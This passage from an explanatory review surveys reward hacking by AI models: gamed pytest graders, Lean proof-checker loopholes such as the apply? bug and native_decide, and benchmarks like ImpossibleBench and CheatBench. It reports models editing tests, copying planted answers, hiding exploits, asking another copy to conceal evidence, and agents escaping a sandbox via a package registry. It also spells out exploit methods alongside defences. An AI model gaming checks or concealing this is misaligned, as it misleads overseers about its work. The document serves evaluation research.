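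| Searching the repository's history | Answer is out of reach | 21.11% | 56.55% | −0.036 |
| Looking up the fix in external sources | Answer is out of reach | 7.03% | 61.69% | +0.010 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | Answer is out of reach | 4.32% | 72.34% | +0.054 |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | None directly | 8.78% | 56.39% | −0.023 |

Retrieving the solution has the strongest positive association with passing. Trajectories that include it have a pass rate 12.35 points above the overall rate, but the phi value is small, partly because there are few such trajectories. The behaviours that involve the tests, the configuration or the local history are all associated with lower pass rates.

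Before the measurement, the Qwen Team had hardened these tasks by removing commits made after the original pull request and cutting off network access where a task did not need it. It concludes that the hardening reduced the advantage of several known shortcuts, while actively searching for a solution still helped. The figures fit this conclusion, but agents may also be more likely to read old commits or alter the test configuration when they are stuck, in which case the lower pass rates would partly reflect harder tasks. The table cannot separate these explanations because it doesn't compare attempts at the same task with and without each behaviour.

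The frequencies count behaviours the team calls "hacking-susceptible", so they are also not rates of gaming. Some of the team's own examples look like ordinary work. In qutebrowser, a web browser, an agent planned to skip certain tests on versions of an underlying library where the feature could not work, which developers do routinely. Searching the commit history is also normal, and there is much less in it to copy once the later commits are gone.

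A behaviour with a negative correlation can still be harmful. About 15.5% of all trajectories both fitted code to the visible tests and passed (30.00% × 51.62%), compared with about 3.1% that retrieved a solution and passed. If a fifth of the passes in the first group depended on test-specific code, they would be about as numerous as all the passes with a retrieved solution. The table cannot show the true fraction.

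### From o3 to later models

METR's 2025 cases were among the clearest early demonstrations that leading models would use these methods without being prompted to. METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its collection of mostly software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, or roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed the scorer in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, but adds that the tasks may also have been harder and that the agent software was different. It saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 but gave detailed examples only for o3.

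Misunderstanding does not explain all of these cases. After o3 produced the plan for its GPU kernel, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still gamed it in 14 of 20 attempts. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently maintained that it had done what the user wanted.

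The shortcuts in o3's code tended to be undisguised. A comment in the GPU kernel stated that the program would return the precomputed answer if it could find it. METR warned that penalising models for visible gaming might teach them to hide it.

Later models show signs of more concealment. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its model Mythos Preview deleted an exploit after using it, to avoid detection. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These individual incidents don't establish how common concealment has become.

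GPT-5.6 Sol also sought information that the evaluators had tried to withhold, while many of o3's exploits used a scoring function that it could read openly. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than any other public model's in METR's evaluations with the same agent software. Better detection or the wording of the tasks could account for part of the difference, but METR's finding at least shows that the problem continued after o3.

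Newer models differ, however, in how readily they copy gaming from a teammate. Hu and colleagues tested 14 models, using as the teammate a small open model that had learned to submit reporting hooks. Each of the 14 received ten of the teammate's passing submissions from other tasks as references. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a confirmed hack in 84.9% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. When the teammate's submissions used early exits instead, the rate for Opus 4.7 was 18.6%. The researchers think hooks spread more easily because a configuration file looks like reusable test infrastructure, whereas a bare exit command has no apparent connection with solving the task.

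## How proof checkers are gamed

A proof checker is harder to game than a test suite, because the kernel checks every step and a hard-coded answer won't pass. But the kernel is only one part of how a benchmark decides whether a theorem is proved. In a typical harness, a script searches the submission for forbidden words, Lean's front end translates the text into a proof term, the kernel checks the term, and the script reads Lean's messages to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that the kernel provides certainty at only one point in this process. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, or whether the harness read the result correctly.

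### Unfinished proofs and the word "sorry"

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. A mathematician who has finished two steps of a three-step proof can write `sorry` for the third, and Lean will check the rest. The placeholder relies on an axiom named `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of any statement. Lean normally warns that the declaration uses `sorry`, but the file still compiles.

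A harness therefore has to check for missing proofs as well as errors. The simplest way is to search the submitted text for the word "sorry", but this misses the tactic `admit`, which has the same effect, and other commands that can introduce `sorryAx` without either word.

The placeholder can also be outside the submission. Benchmark files often state each unsolved problem with `sorry` in place of its proof, and Lean lets later code cite such a statement as if it were proved. If the harness loads the problem file along with the submission, a prover can cite the unproved statement and finish in one line. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it available to later code.

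The command `#print axioms` is much more reliable than a text search. It traces everything a theorem depends on and lists the axioms. Ordinary proofs that use Mathlib depend on at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when a type is divided into classes. If the list also includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing, whatever the source text contains.

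### The "apply?" bug

Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean's `apply?` tactic could completely hide a missing step in a proof. `apply?` searches the library for theorems that fit the current goal and prints suggestions. People use it while working on a proof, then replace it with one of the suggestions. When `apply?` could not close the goal, it inserted a synthetic `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean continue after an error, but it did not log an error. Lean generally holds back later messages that involve a synthetic `sorry`, because the original error should already have been reported.

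The exploit also needed a problem with universes, the levels into which Lean sorts types to avoid paradoxes such as a set of all sets. `Cardinal`, Mathlib's type for the sizes of finite and infinite sets, needs a universe level, and Lean cannot always work out which one. The affected proofs went wrong as follows:

1. The proof converts whole numbers to cardinals and back, which leaves a universe level undetermined.
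2. `apply?` fails to prove the goal and inserts a synthetic `sorry` without logging an error.
3. Lean runs into the universe problem and abandons the theorem before sending it to the kernel.
4. Lean would have issued its warning about `sorry` in a step it never reached, so no warning appears.
5. The harness finds no error, no warning and no "sorry" in the text, and counts the theorem as proved.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report this failure in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a family of theorem-proving models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One was a proof of a problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 olympiad-level problems. The family's 7-billion-parameter model produced the other two, for problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark based on the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition.

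One of the Putnam problems concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If the matrix contains an a × b block of 1s, the task is to prove that ab ≤ n. The model's proof relied on this chain, where toNat converts a cardinal to a whole number:

ab = toNat(ab) ≤ toNat(n) = n

The first and last steps are trivial, and the middle step is the theorem itself, which the model justified only with `apply?`. The proof never used the fact that the rows are orthogonal, although the claim is false without that condition. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s is itself a block with ab = 4 and n = 2.

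### An incomplete proof of putnam_1997_b5

The same tactic can leave a theorem in place with the gap still in its proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) gives the example of putnam_1997_b5, a problem from PutnamBench. Let T(n) be a tower of n twos, so that T(1) = 2, T(2) = 4, T(3) = 16 and T(4) = 65,536. The task is to prove that T(n) and T(n − 1) leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every n ≥ 2.

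DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B submitted what looks like an ordinary proof by induction, with a base case, an inductive step and a few lines that combine them. The inductive step is the difficult part. It must show that T(k + 1) and T(k) leave the same remainder when divided by k + 1, assuming that T(k) and T(k − 1) leave the same remainder when divided by k. The assumption is of little direct help because the divisor has changed. The model wrote a series of automatic tactics, with `apply?` near the end, and wrapped several of them in `try`, which lets a proof continue when a tactic fails.

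The file compiled and did not contain the word "sorry", so Vamshi and Yang's harness counted it as a success. They then added the line `#print axioms putnam_1997_b5` and compiled the file again. Lean listed the axioms `propext`, `sorryAx`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The presence of `sorryAx` shows that the proof was incomplete. When they removed the `apply?` branch, the file no longer compiled.

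In the cases Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, Lean dropped the theorem, so running `#print axioms` on it would return an error. A harness also needs to treat a missing theorem as a failure.

### The effect on solve counts

Vamshi and Yang ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled, across three models and four benchmarks. For each model, they compared independent sampling with tree search. In independent sampling, the model writes a fixed number of complete proofs. In tree search, the model first drafts plans in English, and the program returns to the plans that have scored well so far. The table gives the number of PutnamBench problems solved, out of 659, for two of the models.

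| Model | Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Independent | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Independent | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Independent | 32 | 18 | 18 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Independent | 128 | 22 | 22 |
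| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Tree search | 32 | 26 | 26 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Tree search | 128 | 36 | 36 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of DeepSeek's solutions, enough to reverse its ranking against Goedel with tree search. DeepSeek appeared to win by 27 to 26 and by 44 to 36, but after the audit it lost by 16 to 26 and by 25 to 36. With 128 independent attempts instead of 32, DeepSeek appeared to solve five more problems, but after the audit the increase was only one.

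Tree search may encourage the exploit because it scores a plan partly by the share of its attempts that compile, so a plan that leads to a gamed proof scores higher and receives more attempts. Search produced more gamed proofs than independent sampling (11 against 4, and 19 against 8), but it also produced more genuine ones, and at 128 attempts the gamed share was about the same for both methods. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to search, and each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run.

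Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude from the bug that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward, but Vamshi and Yang's results do not support a claim that broad. They found no accepted proof from Goedel or the third model, Kimina-Prover, that depended on `sorryAx`, though both models were trained partly by reinforcement learning. They also found none from DeepSeek on the other three benchmarks in these runs. On one of these benchmarks, a set of graduate-level physics problems, DeepSeek wrote code resembling the exploit for one problem in 200, but none of those attempts compiled.

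A model's solve count can fall after a Lean upgrade even if the model was not gaming the checker. Vamshi and Yang cite measurements in which the same 32-billion-parameter Goedel model solved 90% of miniF2F under an older version of Mathlib and 80% under a newer one, a drop they attribute to the software versions. New releases rename theorems and change how tactics behave, which can break proofs written in the style a model learned.

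### Added axioms and compiled code

A prover can also add an axiom that assumes the goal. To prove a statement `P`, the submission can declare `axiom h : P` and then cite `h` as the proof. The kernel accepts this because it checks what follows from the axioms, not whether they are true. The new axiom appears in the output of `#print axioms`, so a harness can reject it by allowing only the three standard axioms. Unsound axioms can also come from the benchmark itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on ProverBench, a set of 325 problems released by DeepSeek, and found 199 instances of unsound axioms.

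The tactic `native_decide` raises a different problem, because Lean's kernel does not check the calculation behind the proof. Lean can settle some statements by running a procedure that returns true or false, such as a test of whether a number is prime. With the ordinary tactic `decide`, the kernel runs the procedure itself, which can be very slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer using an axiom named `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which in effect states that the compiled code gave the right answer.

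Using Lean's `native_decide` tactic means trusting Lean's whole compiler, along with any replacement code that a programmer has attached to a function with the `implemented_by` attribute. This attribute exists so that compiled programs can use a faster version of the function. Suppose a submission defines a function that always returns 0 and attaches a replacement that returns 1. The kernel can prove from the definition that the result is 0, while `native_decide` runs the replacement and accepts that the result is 1. Anything can be proved from this contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that such replacements and compiler bugs have both produced proofs of `False`, a statement that should have no proof.

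Mathematicians legitimately use `native_decide` for long calculations, and a theorem proved this way is true if the compiler works correctly. A benchmark meant to accept only kernel-checked proofs has to forbid it, and an allowlist of the three standard axioms does so automatically.

### Changes to the theorem

An axiom check does not detect a submission that proves a different statement from the one assigned. Suppose the task is to prove that a formula always produces a prime number. A submission could redefine `Prime` before the theorem so that it is true of every number. The text of the theorem would look the same, and the proof would be valid and would use only the usual axioms.

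*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), a paper on a theorem-proving model with 560 billion parameters, describes submissions that contradicted the original statement, altered its conditions, or added axioms to get past the Lean server. Others changed the context in which Lean compiled the theorem. The team built a check against these changes. It converts the original statement and the submission into abstract syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its layout, and requires the relevant parts to match exactly. The team used the check to filter training data, as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, and to verify proofs in the evaluation.

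With these checks in force, the model solved 28.9% of PutnamBench with up to 32 attempts per problem and 41.5% with up to 220. The scores do not include the number of submissions the check rejected, so they cannot be used to measure how much gaming would have added. The LongCat Team also ran Lean 4.15, a version in which Vamshi and Yang confirmed that `apply?` could still leave `sorryAx` in an accepted proof. Comparing statements cannot detect that exploit, because it leaves the statement unchanged.

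### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug is the most serious fault a kernel can have. It lets someone prove `False`, and from that any other theorem, while the list of axioms can still look normal.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) cites Lean's release notes for two recent sets of soundness fixes. Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three issues that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI systems. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to construct two different proofs of `False`.

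The task in this test was to break Lean, and the results led to repairs. They are not evidence that any prover has used a kernel bug to pass off an unproved theorem as proved. By contrast, DeepSeek's use of `apply?` was gaming because the model submitted the results as solutions to mathematical problems. Still, a system that can find soundness bugs when asked might also find one while trying to prove a difficult theorem.

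The repairs do not show that the kernel is now free of such bugs. Kang and Kim point out that no number of passed tests can establish that a kernel accepts only valid proofs, because that claim covers every possible submission. They say the risk can be reduced by checking each proof again with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct in another formal theory, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect.

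Researchers often keep a benchmark on an old version of Lean so that scores stay comparable and proofs still compile, but this also preserves the old version's bugs.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

Even when every part of Lean works correctly, the formal statement can be too weak, contradict itself, or be false.

Weak statements often omit part of the problem. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. Another olympiad problem defines a function f and requires the value of f(4, 1981), while the Lean version requires only a rule that relates each value of f(4, y) to the next.

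A statement with contradictory assumptions is even easier to prove. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, gives a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on in which, for every positive whole number n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the Lean version also allows n to be 0. In Mathlib, the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies 0 = 1, from which a prover can derive the conclusion in a line or two without any number theory.

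Lean's arithmetic can also make a true statement false. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Another FormalMath problem is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic. For example, a = 1 gives 2, and so does b = 3, because 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. But in the Lean version, 9 − 12 is 0, so b = 3 gives 5. No other value of b gives 2 either, so the statement can't be proved.

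Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such faults on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, a total of 10,318 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate that the problem was defective. Neither figure is an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems and many of the uncertified findings are only possible hazards.

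The faults can move scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. However, the provers they tested had lower pass rates on a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, because the corrections strengthened statements that had been too weak. In a benchmark with both kinds of fault, the errors can partly cancel out, so the overall score can look plausible even though the results for many individual problems are wrong.

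A prover that exploits a faulty formal statement has gamed the checker if its task was to solve the original problem, but not if its task was to prove the statement as written. For example, a proof from 0 = 1 does not solve the original problem, because it would not work once the statement was corrected. In a borderline case, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, resolved Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the version it proved was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

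The risk is greater when the system also writes the formal statement. The LongCat Team judged some official benchmark statements inconsistent with the original problems and replaced them with versions written by its own model. The replacements may well be better, but the team's scores depend partly on how the model interpreted the problems. They are also harder to compare with published scores based on the official statements.

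### Proofs about programs

Program verification has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of a sorting function that always returns the empty list. Unproved assumptions can also make a goal easier. In Dafny, an `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. A program that assumes its input is already sorted needs no proof that it sorts correctly. If it assumes something false, the verifier will accept any claim about the code that follows. A precondition that no input can satisfy has a similar effect, because the specification then requires nothing of the program.

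After models exploited weak specifications in the Dafny training run, Tan removed tasks whose specifications were incomplete or exploitable. In a later run on the filtered tasks, the model could also revise its programs in response to the verifier's messages, and the verified pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This result cannot be compared directly with the 58.1% from the earlier run because the tasks and method differed, but it is probably a better measure of skill.

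Even with a good specification, a proof covers only a formal model of the system. Tan gives the example of Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for defining who may access what. Its developers wrote a formal specification in Lean and rigorously tested the Rust production code against it. Their Lean proofs about the specification are certain, but the connection between the specification and the production code depends on testing.

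Kang and Kim make the same distinction in their account of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment. The agents got out through the package registry, a service for downloading software and the only component with internet access. OpenAI had relied on testing, not on a proof that escape was impossible. But even a valid proof would not have protected against the escape if its model of the environment had left out the registry.

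### What the defences leave open

The table shows which defences would detect each problem if a harness used them one at a time and the submission had not tampered with their output. The allowlist accepts only the three standard axioms, and the comparison is with the official formal statement.

| Problem | Search for "sorry" | Axiom allowlist | Statement comparison | Independent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
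| `sorry` in the submitted text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `sorryAx` left by `apply?` | No | Yes | No | No |
| An added axiom | No | Yes | No | No |
| `native_decide` | No | Yes | No | Yes, unless it trusts compiled code |
| An altered theorem or definition | No | No | Yes | No |
| A bug in Lean's kernel | No | No | No | Yes, unless it has the same bug |
| A flawed official statement | No | No | No | No |

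Code that runs during the build could realistically tamper with the output of `#print axioms`, much as a reporting hook can change pytest results. Comparator avoids this by checking the exported proof outside the build sandbox, and it also applies an axiom allowlist.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend strict checking of this kind, but they list the `apply?` bug among the problems that comparator does not solve. This is hard to reconcile with how the tool works. If Lean drops a theorem before the kernel checks it, the exported file should contain no proof for comparator to accept. If Lean keeps the theorem with `sorryAx`, the allowlist should reject it. Their caution is more persuasive for bugs in the kernel that comparator uses.

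A second kernel, such as Carneiro's Lean4Lean, offers some protection against kernel bugs because an exploit would have to work against two separately written programs. The protection is weaker if one program copies the other's design, since both may contain the same mistake. A second kernel doesn't help when the theorem is misstated, because both kernels will correctly accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

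Checking a formal statement against the original problem takes judgment, and language models can only partly replace experts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems. It detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It is therefore useful for deciding which statements a person should read first, but not for approving them.

The amount of material to read is growing quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. Kang and Kim report that the catalogue includes a formalised result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, and lists its review status as unchecked.

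## How often systems game checkers, and why

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that the checker accepts, whether or not they are correct. A model trained against weak checkers can therefore learn to game them. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that models may have had chances to learn such strategies before evaluation. How often a model games a checker also depends on the task, the instructions and the available shortcuts. Published rates for recent models range from under 1% to over 75%.

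### How training reinforces false accepts

Moya and colleagues analyse training with a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some incorrect ones. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of passes that are false accepts. The model then answers correctly with probability p(1 − q). Training tries only to raise p, and q plays no part in its objective. Moya and colleagues prove that the pass rate rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment,

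p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass, and the left side is the correctness lost because a growing share of passing answers are wrong.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a programming task: a correct program, a lookup table that passes the tests, and a program that fails. The model has a score for each answer and gives that answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. At first it gives the correct program 20% of the time, the lookup table 30% and the failing program 50%. Training repeatedly moves the scores in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, with these approximate results.

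| Pass rate (p) | Correct program | Lookup table | False share of passes (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 70% | 26% | 44% | 63% |
| 85% | 28% | 57% | 67% |
| 95% | 25% | 70% | 73% |
| 99% | 17% | 82% | 83% |

The correct program and the lookup table are both accepted, so both become more common at first as the failing program becomes rarer. Once few failures remain, the lookup table can become more common only by replacing the correct program. The pass rate never falls, but when it reaches 99%, the model is correct less often than it was at the start.

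If the model had started with the correct program at 30% and the lookup table at 20%, the two columns would swap, and correct programs would reach 82%. The checker rewards both answers equally, so training in this small example favours whichever is already more common.

Real models share parameters across many answers, so changing one answer also changes others. Moya and colleagues show that the false share of passes grows whenever

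(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the average directions of parameter change that make correct answers, false accepts and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because false accepts contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of the passes. The first term is positive when a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones also makes false accepts more likely relative to correct ones. In the three-answer model the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the false share grows only when it exceeds one half.

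This suggests that weak checkers are most dangerous on hard tasks. If a model almost never finds a correct answer, even a rare trick can account for most of its passes.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so no monitor can detect false accepts from that record alone. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and they reversed the trend by auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results in training. Their theory assumes a fixed checker, no false rejects and noise-free updates. Real training departs from all three assumptions, so the theory explains how gaming can grow but does not predict how much a given training run will produce.

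### Wrong fixes in training data

Some public training tasks accept wrong answers. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by writing patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. A task counted as hackable if one of these patches passed but behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for an average of 57.8% over three runs. One patch disabled the fix whenever either of two particular test functions had called the code.

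Different behaviour is not always wrong, since an issue can leave details open. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue mentions, the rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attackers were also told to look for weaknesses, so the figures measure what the tests would accept, not how often a model would happen to produce it during training.

The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, trained it to imitate 5,016 trajectories, all of which ended in a patch that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the issue describes. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering or formatting. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and classified 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong fixes. After a second model's review, 6.4% were classified as wrong by both models and 10.5%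 by at least one. No person labelled the cases. The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, another public training set, and 2.3% for a sample of 384 trajectories from a training set released by NVIDIA.

Some of these wrong fixes were plainly attempts to game the tests. One patch checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table. Others could be ordinary mistakes, such as a registry that loaded only 400 of 589 components.

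Rajan makes no claim about the effect on the trained models, but cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points. This small change is consistent with the three-answer model, in which false accepts that made up 7% of passes would die out. Weak tests are more likely to do damage where correct answers are scarce.

### Training against a leaky grader

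Hu and colleagues deliberately created such a situation. They trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard contest problems. The reward came from the pytest grader described earlier, which a model can fool with early exits, objects that always compare as equal, and reporting hooks. The strict evaluator was used only to measure the results, not to set the reward.

In one set of runs, the system prompt described the three exploits and either asked the model to use them or prohibited their use. Over 500 training steps, all four models passed the leaky grader more and more often, while their pass rate under the strict evaluator stayed near zero. The prohibitions delayed and reduced the gaming but did not prevent it.

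In the other set, the models had read synthetic documents about the test environment in an earlier stage of training, much as a commercial model might read public documentation for pytest, and the prompt contained nothing about the exploits. All four models again learned to game the grader. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly exited early, while the larger of the two Qwen models mostly used hooks.

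After training, the models could still recognize exploits. The smaller Qwen model identified the three methods as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

The experiment shows that training can turn knowledge of an exploit into a habit. Because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the weak grader, it does not show how often this happens at AI companies, whose training tasks and checkers are mostly private. Tests of finished models give a better idea of how often those models game checkers.

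### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measure gaming with tests that no honest solution can pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style problems, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, if the correct count for some input is 2, the test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require different results for the same input.

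The agent can read and edit the tests and may submit up to ten times. It is instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are flawed. A pass therefore means the agent broke the specification, so the pass rate is the gaming rate. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the original fix or an empty patch could still pass.

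GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The problems differed, and so did the setup. On SWE-bench the agent had several tools and worked across many files, while on LiveCodeBench it had no tools and wrote a single program. The same model can therefore appear to cheat often or rarely depending on its working conditions.

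Models also differed in their methods. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one, a function counted how many times the tests had called it and returned one answer on the first call and another on the second. This is one of the few ways to pass two contradictory tests without editing either.

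A pass on ImpossibleBench almost certainly breaks the instructions, but impossible tasks are an unusual situation. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that inconsistent tests can lead an agent to correct a test and openly report the change. Such a repair would still break the instruction not to edit tests, but it is less troubling than a program that secretly counts its calls. GPT-5's 76% rate applies to impossible tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often the model games tests that it could pass honestly.

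### Shortcuts beside solvable tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on tasks that can all be done honestly but usually have a shortcut available. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Thaman ran 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on 40 instances each, then used fixed rules to search the records of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as copying answers from the grader's files, editing the evaluation code or inventing intermediate results. Thaman also checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms.

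In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. Solving it honestly took about eight tool calls. o3 finished in two calls by listing the folder, noticing a file of precomputed answers that the task description did not mention, and copying the answers.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training on text but had a rate of 0.6%. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rate was far higher in all four families of tasks. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap, but it does rule out the architecture and the initial training data.

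Thaman also made a harder variant of each task, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. The available exploits stayed the same, but the median honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be convincing alone, but increases in all 13 models are unlikely to be due to chance.

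Task length had a similar effect. When Thaman linked tasks into sequences of up to seven steps, exploit rates stayed low for one or two steps and jumped at the fifth. In every task family, the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses withheld data. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts once they have to submit work without knowing whether it is right. The jump is consistent with this explanation, but the fifth step could also simply be harder.

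### Planted answers

Phan and colleagues' CheatBench extends beyond programming to ten categories of work, including mathematics, writing, protein design and board games. Each agent task has a context that implies independent work, a clue that leads to an answer, and a specific act that counts as cheating. In one task, an agent designs a protein for a manager who will assess the agent's ability. An old log file gives the location of a colleague's accepted designs. Reading the log doesn't count as cheating, but opening the colleague's file does, even if the agent never uses what it finds.

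Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected on this task and then found the colleague's file. It wrote that it should not look at the file because using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in its next command.

Phan and colleagues tested nine agents and gave ten categories of work equal weight in the overall rates. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 77.9%. Rates varied widely between kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in five categories but opened the planted proofs in 62% of the mathematics runs. In software engineering, where the forbidden act was looking for the existing fix, for example in the repository's history, rates ranged from 0% for three agents to 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The nine agents averaged about 22% in software engineering and 57% overall.

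One reason for this difference may be that honest work can't pass several of the other tasks. The protein checker accepts only the planted sequences. The jigsaw task asks for the number of pieces in a picture, but its checker rejects the true number and accepts an unrelated one. The writing grader passes only text that nearly matches another candidate's. These tasks resemble ImpossibleBench, except that the agent doesn't know why honest work fails. This can't explain the high rates of 52% to 98% in mathematics, because those tasks have no correctness checker that could have rejected the agents' work.

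The harness, the software surrounding the model, also affects how often a model games checkers. Over the nine categories that use a harness, Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with Meta's own and 96.6% with Terminus-2, a general one. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed, from 51.7% to 49.2%, although its rates in individual categories moved by as much as 40 points.

### The same models in another test

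Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Reward hacking is one of its 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three of the models it names also appear in CheatBench.

| Model | CheatBench, overall | CheatBench, software only | Gray Swan |
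|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
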